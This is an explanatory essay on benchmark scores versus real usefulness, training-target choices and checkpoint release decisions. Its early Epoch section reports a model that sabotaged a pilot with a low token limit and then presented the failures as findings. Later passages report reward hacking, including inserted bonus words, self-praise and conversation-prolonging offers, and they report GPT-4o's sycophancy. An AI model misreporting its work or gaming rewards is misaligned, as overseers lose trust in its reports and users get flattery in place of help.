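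In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

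Epoch grades this work by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score is the share of rubric items the output meets, counting only the items that apply to a human employee. An output that scores 65% therefore still fails the task, and someone would have to reject or fix it. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

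The October round had only 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got one attempt at each task, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for the average difference would be about 20 points either way. A 17-point gap could then be due to chance.

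The choice of tasks can also reverse the order of the models. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx test from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the test despite doing badly at software engineering. Nearly equal overall scores can hide such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 overall scores of 166 and 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

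### Why these gaps don't show that exam tuning caused them

None of these studies varied how a model was tuned. Bean and colleagues compared GPT-4o alone with the same GPT-4o, with the same training, in conversation. The two conditions differed in who described the problem and who gave the final answer. Hong and colleagues list three reasons why benchmark scores exceed performance on real work, but they didn't test how much each contributes. The first is training to the benchmark, which they compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. The others are that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and that many are designed to track progress between models, not to compare them with people.

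Incomplete questions could produce much of the gap without any exam tuning. Suppose that in 70% of conversations the user ends up with the answer the model would have given alone, and in the other 30% communication fails and the user falls back on an unaided answer. Then

T = 0.7M + 0.3P.

For physics with GPT-4o, this gives 0.7 × 97 + 0.3 × 55 = 84, the score Chang and colleagues observed. It also comes within 2 points on elementary and high school math, though it is about 8 points too high for college math and 7 too low for moral scenarios. The 70% was chosen to fit, so this doesn't prove that conversations work this way. But it shows that a better model can have a larger gap because its users lose more when communication fails. A larger gap in a new release therefore doesn't by itself show that the newer model is worse at conversation.

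People can also fail to benefit from AI that isn't a chat assistant. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and either way did worse than the AI alone.

The interface is another possible cause. Evaluators usually test a model through an API, a connection for software, while most people use a chatbot with its own system prompt, tools and settings. API scores don't reliably carry over to chatbots, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). ChatBench's ban on pasting the question was also part of its interface, and it probably made the gap larger than it would be for users who can paste.

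Exam tuning could still contribute to the gap. In experiments by Wei, Yang and colleagues, a right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. A model trained that way might suggest a diagnosis for the student's headache without asking how suddenly it began, which would lower *T*. Tuning could instead raise only *M*, which would widen the gap without harming users. The existing studies can't distinguish these effects from each other or from the other causes.

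### A trial that could isolate the effect of tuning

A developer could test whether exam-focused tuning serves people better by randomly assigning users to four groups. The first two would use models trained from the same checkpoint, one with exam-focused tuning and the other with equally long training on ordinary conversations and writing. The third would use the original checkpoint, since the second model might do better only because conversation training helped. The fourth, assigned no assistant, would show whether any of the models helps.

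All the models should have the same settings and interface, and users shouldn't know which one they are using. Before the trial, the developer should check that the exam-tuned version scores higher on held-out exam questions. If it doesn't, the trial can't show how a higher exam score affects users.

Each participant should use the same version of the model throughout, since habits learned with one could affect how they use the other. They should do some fixed tasks, so that the groups can be compared, and bring some of their own. For a fixed task, a participant might receive a tenant's lease, the landlord's message and a note that the tenant still needs a reference, then write a letter in reply with the model's help. A housing adviser who doesn't know which version was used would then judge whether the letter is legally sound and fit to send. The developer should also record how long the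 letter took to write.

METR's recruiting problem would mostly disappear in the groups that have a model, because nobody in them has to work without AI. The developer should still collect each person's own tasks before assigning that person a version of the model. Anyone who stops early should be counted in their original group. Otherwise, a version that frustrates people so much that they leave could look better than it is.

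The trial needs to be fairly large. For a success rate near *p*, the number of independent responses needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* is about

n = 16·p(1 − p) / d².

With a success rate of 60%, a developer needs about 1,500 responses per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. The 600 per group in the medical study would be enough to detect a difference of 8 points. If each person does several tasks, the developer needs more responses, because results from the same person tend to be similar.

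Simulated users would be cheaper, but the medical study shows they can be misleading. Chang and colleagues got better results after training a simulator on real conversations. For questions it hadn't seen, the correlation between its accuracy and that of real users rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. But for Llama, the model's free-reply score alone had a correlation of 0.61 with real users' accuracy. A trained simulator could help a developer discard weak versions before the trial, but it could not replace the people in it.

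Suppose the version trained on ordinary conversations scores 70% on the trial's tasks when working alone, and its users succeed 58% of the time. The exam-tuned version scores 82% alone. If its users succeed 63% of the time, they are better served, even though the interaction gap has grown from 12 points to 19. With 1,500 responses per group, the confidence interval for that 5-point improvement would be about 1.5 to 8.5 points. If its users succeed only 52% of the time, they are worse served than they would be by the conversation-trained version. Comparing both versions with the original checkpoint would show whether the exam tuning did harm or the conversation training helped.

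Graders could then use the conversations to help explain the result, recording whether the user supplied the necessary facts, whether the model asked for missing ones, whether it gave a correct answer and whether the user adopted it. If users of both versions leave out the same facts but the exam-tuned version asks for them half as often, the developer knows what to fix. The result would apply only to the tuning recipe and starting model tested, so a developer who plans to reuse the recipe should repeat the trial on a second model.

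## Choosing training targets and deciding what to release

A user trial can show whether a tuning recipe helped, but it is too slow and expensive to repeat for every checkpoint. A developer also needs a training target and cheaper tests for choosing among versions. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

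### General training after exam-directed training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores for five versions of the model. R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning. It solved hard problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For Dev1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Dev2 added reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. For Dev3, DeepSeek restarted from the base model (*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 2025) and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The final R1 added reinforcement learning on a mix of reasoning problems and general requests.

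| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese math olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
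| ArenaHard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Because of the restarts, only two steps show the effect of further training on the same model. From Dev1 to Dev2, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points, but IFEval barely changed and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. From Dev3 to R1, the mixed training added only 1.7 points on AIME but 5.2 on IFEval, 16.7 on ArenaHard and 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

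The ArenaHard gain probably overstates how much R1 improved. To build its reward for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of answers using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so R1 trained toward something close to that test's grading. A program grades IFEval, so the gain there can't come from matching a judge model's preferences. R1 also scored 4.3 points lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and 9.3 lower on CNMO, so a developer who only wanted to solve olympiad problems might have preferred R1-Zero.

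The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison, because each stage of Qwen3-32B's training continued from the one before. After reinforcement learning on reasoning, the Qwen team fine-tuned the model on answers with and without reasoning, so that users could switch reasoning off. To preserve the model's existing skills, the team used the model's own outputs as the examples with reasoning. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria. The scores below are with reasoning on.

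| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After mixed fine-tuning | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA (noticing false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| LengthCtrl (writing to a given length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
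| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The Qwen team noticed the losses in math and code and chose to "accept this performance trade-off" for versatility. The model lost 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench and gained 12 on IFEval. The last three tests in the table are Qwen's own, so outsiders can't check how closely the training tasks resembled them. The team suspects that broader training weakened the model's specialized skills, but it didn't test this.

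Combining reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one model has its own risks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that the largest original Qwen3 model, with reasoning off, did worse than the older Qwen2.5-72B on a benchmark of business tasks. In July 2025 Qwen released separate reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the new non-reasoning version of the largest model came first on the same benchmark. The separation may have helped, but Qwen could also have changed other parts of the training.

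Developers can also add general material earlier, in the SFT data. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) compared Tülu 3's data with SmolTalk, another open collection. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up about 10% of the Tülu data and 30% of SmolTalk. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.4 over 14 benchmarks after training on SmolTalk and 50.3 after training on the Tülu data, although its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, was 4 points lower with SmolTalk. More conversation therefore did little harm to exam scores outside code, but none of the 14 benchmarks measured whether it made the model better at conversation.

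Djuhera and colleagues then kept only the examples that a model had rated highest for quality. The Llama model trained on these did worse at following instructions and coding than one trained on a representative sample of the Tülu data. A developer who filters by quality should check that the filter hasn't removed most examples of any one skill.

### Rewarding open-ended answers

Right-or-wrong rewards don't cover requests like the tenant's letter, so developers need another way to score them. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had models reason at length before answering real users' requests, then used a learned reward model to score each answer. The researchers used about 7,500 prompts and also trained a matching set of models that answered without reasoning.

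The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. WildBench compares answers to real requests with GPT-4's, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Version | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing | IFEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −7.0 | 32.1 | 55.0 | 75.6 | 45.2 |
| SFT with reasoning | 14.3 | 34.5 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 40.6 |
| SFT and RL with reasoning | 50.4 | 58.7 | 84.3 | 57.1 | 45.2 |
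| SFT and RL without reasoning | 42.0 | 45.6 | 83.6 | 61.2 | 50.6 |

The training greatly improved the chat scores, and reasoning added to the gain. But in the version with reasoning, the IFEval score fell by 18.5 points. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas". A program can check that easily, so developers who train with a preference-based reward should keep programmed checks for instructions that a program can verify.

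Language models assigned all the chat scores. In a small blind test with human judges, a related Llama model with reasoning beat its counterpart without reasoning on 62% of 50 prompts. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 75%, so this is weak evidence that people prefer the model with reasoning.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested four models that other groups had trained on math and similar reasoning tasks. These did poorly at chat, with WildBench scores from −29.8 to 15.8, while the four models trained with preference rewards and reasoning after SFT scored between 31.0 and 50.4. SimpleRL-Zoo, the only one of the math models trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 4.9, below the 22.2 of Qwen's ordinary 7-billion-parameter assistant but far above the Qwen base model, which scored about −66. The comparison therefore shows that math training was a poor substitute for training on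 chat, not that it made the models worse at chat. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of math and chat prompts, math and chat scores both improved.

The results depended heavily on the reward model. With a weaker one, another Llama model's average chat score was 14.8 instead of 35.4. With a stronger one, the chat score reached 39.0, but the score on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, was 47.7 instead of 61.7. A reward model that is better at judging chat can still produce a model that knows less, or at least answers fewer exam questions correctly.

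Written criteria make the target more explicit. A grader could check that the tenant's letter cites the right law, sets a deadline and stays polite. Developers can also give the grading model a reference answer for comparison, as the Qwen team did for some tasks. Rubrics can encourage padding, so the letter's rubric should also deduct points for false claims and unnecessary text, and people should read some of the highest-scoring letters during training.

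### Keeping some evaluations unseen

A developer needs tests that played no part in choosing the training target. Lambert and colleagues included a test for each main skill in Tülu 3's unseen suite. They designed these tests separately and wrote the prompts more like ordinary requests, with clear instructions and no series of solved examples. One of the tests, IFEval-OOD, has 52 kinds of constraint that IFEval doesn't cover.

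| Skill (8-billion-parameter model) | Development test, after SFT → final | Unseen test, after SFT → final |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 31.5 → 43.7 (MATH) | 32.3 → 35.4 (DeepMind Mathematics) |
| Instructions | 72.8 → 82.4 (IFEval) | 17.6 → 24.3 (IFEval-OOD) |
| Knowledge | 65.9 → 68.2 (MMLU) | 31.9 → 35.7 (GPQA) |
| Reasoning | 67.9 → 66.0 (BigBench-Hard) | 56.2 → 59.3 (AGIEval) |
| Code | 86.2 → 83.9 (HumanEval) | 11.5 → 7.4 (BigCodeBench) |

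Lambert and colleagues conclude that the recipe carried over well, and the average rose on both sets, but the detailed results are more mixed. Math scores rose 12 points on MATH but only 3 on the unseen test. They traced much of this gap to formatting, because MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The models learned to use LaTeX even where it wasn't needed, which interfered with their reasoning and caused errors in the program that extracted the answers. The code score fell, but only by about six of 148 tasks.

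The unseen tests also showed that one set of training data raised the IFEval score without measurably helping the model follow unfamiliar constraints. When Lambert and colleagues left out this data, a set of prompts they had generated from invented personas, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, but the IFEval-OOD score hardly changed (17.6 with the data and 18.0 without).

The team also passed over some reinforcement learning runs that scored higher on the target benchmarks. Some versions reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, about 2 points above the released model on each, but tended to do worse on other tests. A developer can notice this tradeoff only by checking those other tests before choosing a version.

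*Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, reports better results on unfamiliar instructions. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 75.9 to 88.2 on IFEval and from 28.3 to 41.6 on the unseen IFBench. When the team trained on IFEval-style prompts alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Training on a mix of math, code, instructions and chat reached a similar IFEval score without that drop. The mixed run earned lower rewards during training than the single-subject runs but did as well or better on the tests, so a lower training reward doesn't necessarily mean a worse model.

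The Olmo team built a separate model, Olmo 3 Instruct, for everyday requests that need a quick answer. The team controlled answer length during preference tuning, accepting some loss in benchmark scores for shorter, more usable answers. When choosing among checkpoints of the reasoning model, the team looked at the scores and then asked each candidate a set of informal questions, which it calls "vibe tests". These tests are hard to reproduce, but they can reveal annoying habits that nobody thought to measure.

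Mixing the training didn't remove every tradeoff. During the last stage, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on the AIME 2025 math test rose from 23.3 to 57.9, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. The earlier checkpoint might have been the better choice for people who mostly want help with writing.

Once a team has used the results of an unseen test to change its training recipe, that test becomes another development test, and the team needs a new unseen one.

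### How preference targets distort behavior

Replacing exam scores with people's preferences doesn't solve the problem of optimizing for a score. The best-known side effect is longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a common method of preference tuning made answers 10% to 40% longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared answers of similar length and found that between a sixth and a third of the apparent gain from preference tuning disappeared. The rest remained, so the tuning had done more than lengthen the answers.

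Developers can reduce this effect when they collect the comparisons. DeepSeek kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in its reward data similar overall. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on the rule that the larger model's answer is better.

Other side effects are harder to anticipate. As a test, Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, 96% of the reasoning model's answers contained it, and the model without reasoning had caught up by step 100. Even with the normal reward, the share of the reasoning model's answers that ended with an offer designed to prolong the conversation rose by 23 percentage points, and the share that included self-praise, such as "comprehensive", rose by 22. DeepSeek used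 preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final stage because longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

Developers can also target public votes, such as those on Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates the score, as does picking the best of several checkpoints.

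LMArena, the organization that runs Chatbot Arena, replied that all developers could test models before release and that testing helps them find the version people like best. It also called the paper's simulations flawed. Collecting new votes after release would correct a rating that was high by chance, but the developer would still have chosen the version for its appeal to Arena voters.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena rating for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick but released a different version for download. The experimental version had ranked second, and the downloadable one later ranked 32nd. A developer who chose Llama 4 for its Arena rank would therefore have downloaded a different model from the one voters liked. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference, and LMArena changed its rules. Meta said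 that it experiments with many custom versions, and it denied separate rumors that it had trained on test sets.

The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The model did well on the usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later said it would let such concerns block a release even when the scores were good.

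People may like an answer that doesn't serve them well, so a trial should record whether users succeeded at their task as well as which model they preferred.

### A release decision between two checkpoints

Suppose a developer has two candidate models with the made-up scores below. One had mostly exam-directed training, and the other had general training afterward. Before seeing any results, the developer wrote down what each of two products would require, based on the current release's performance and how serious each kind of failure would be.

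| Held-out test | Exam-tuned | Balanced | Required for a math tool | Required for a general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math: correct | 82% | 74% | at least 70% | at least 65% |
| Math: wrong | 17% | 12% | see the penalty below | – |
| Math: answer in the right format | 98% | 97% | at least 95% | – |
| Factual questions: correct | 60% | 57% | – | at least 50% |
| Factual questions: wrong | 36% | 23% | – | at most 30% |
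| Unanswerable questions: asks or declines | 25% | 70% | – | at least 60% |
| Unfamiliar instructions: all followed | 48% | 61% | – | at least 55% |
| Preferred to the current release, adjusted for length | 47% | 56% | – | more than 50% |

The tests include 1,000 math problems, 1,000 factual questions and 600 items of each of the other kinds. A checkpoint meets a requirement only if its entire 95% confidence interval meets it. The minimum for correct factual answers prevents a model from passing by declining to answer almost everything.

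The math tool is for engineers who enter complete equations. It substitutes each solution back into the equation before showing it, so a wrong answer usually just leads to another attempt. The developer therefore decided in advance to deduct a quarter of a point per error and release whichever qualifying checkpoint scored higher. Both checkpoints qualify, with the exam-tuned one scoring 82 − 0.25 × 17 = 77.75 and the balanced one scoring 74 − 0.25 × 12 = 71. The developer releases the exam-tuned checkpoint despite its poor results on letters and vague questions, which don't matter for this tool.

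That choice depends on whether the tool's users can check its answers. The two checkpoints would tie if the developer deducted 1.6 points for each error. For students who couldn't check the answers, the developer might deduct 3 points, and the balanced checkpoint would win by 38 to 31.

The exam-tuned checkpoint fails four requirements for the general assistant. It gives too many wrong factual answers, rarely questions unanswerable requests, fails to follow too many instructions, and hasn't been shown to be better than the current release. The balanced checkpoint meets every requirement, so it goes on to a user trial, even though it solves 8 fewer math problems in every 100.

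If the balanced checkpoint had followed only 57% of the unfamiliar instructions, its interval would have run from 53% to 61%, and it wouldn't have qualified either. The developer would keep the current release and either test more instructions or continue training. Lowering the requirement to 50% at that point would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

The developer could also offer both checkpoints and send math problems to the exam-tuned one. The developer would have to test the combined system, because a question about a medicine dose might look like math and go to the exam-tuned model, which rarely asks for the patient's weight when it is missing. Before either product ships, people who know how it will be used should talk to the model at length, and they should have the authority to stop the release if something the table doesn't measure seems wrong.
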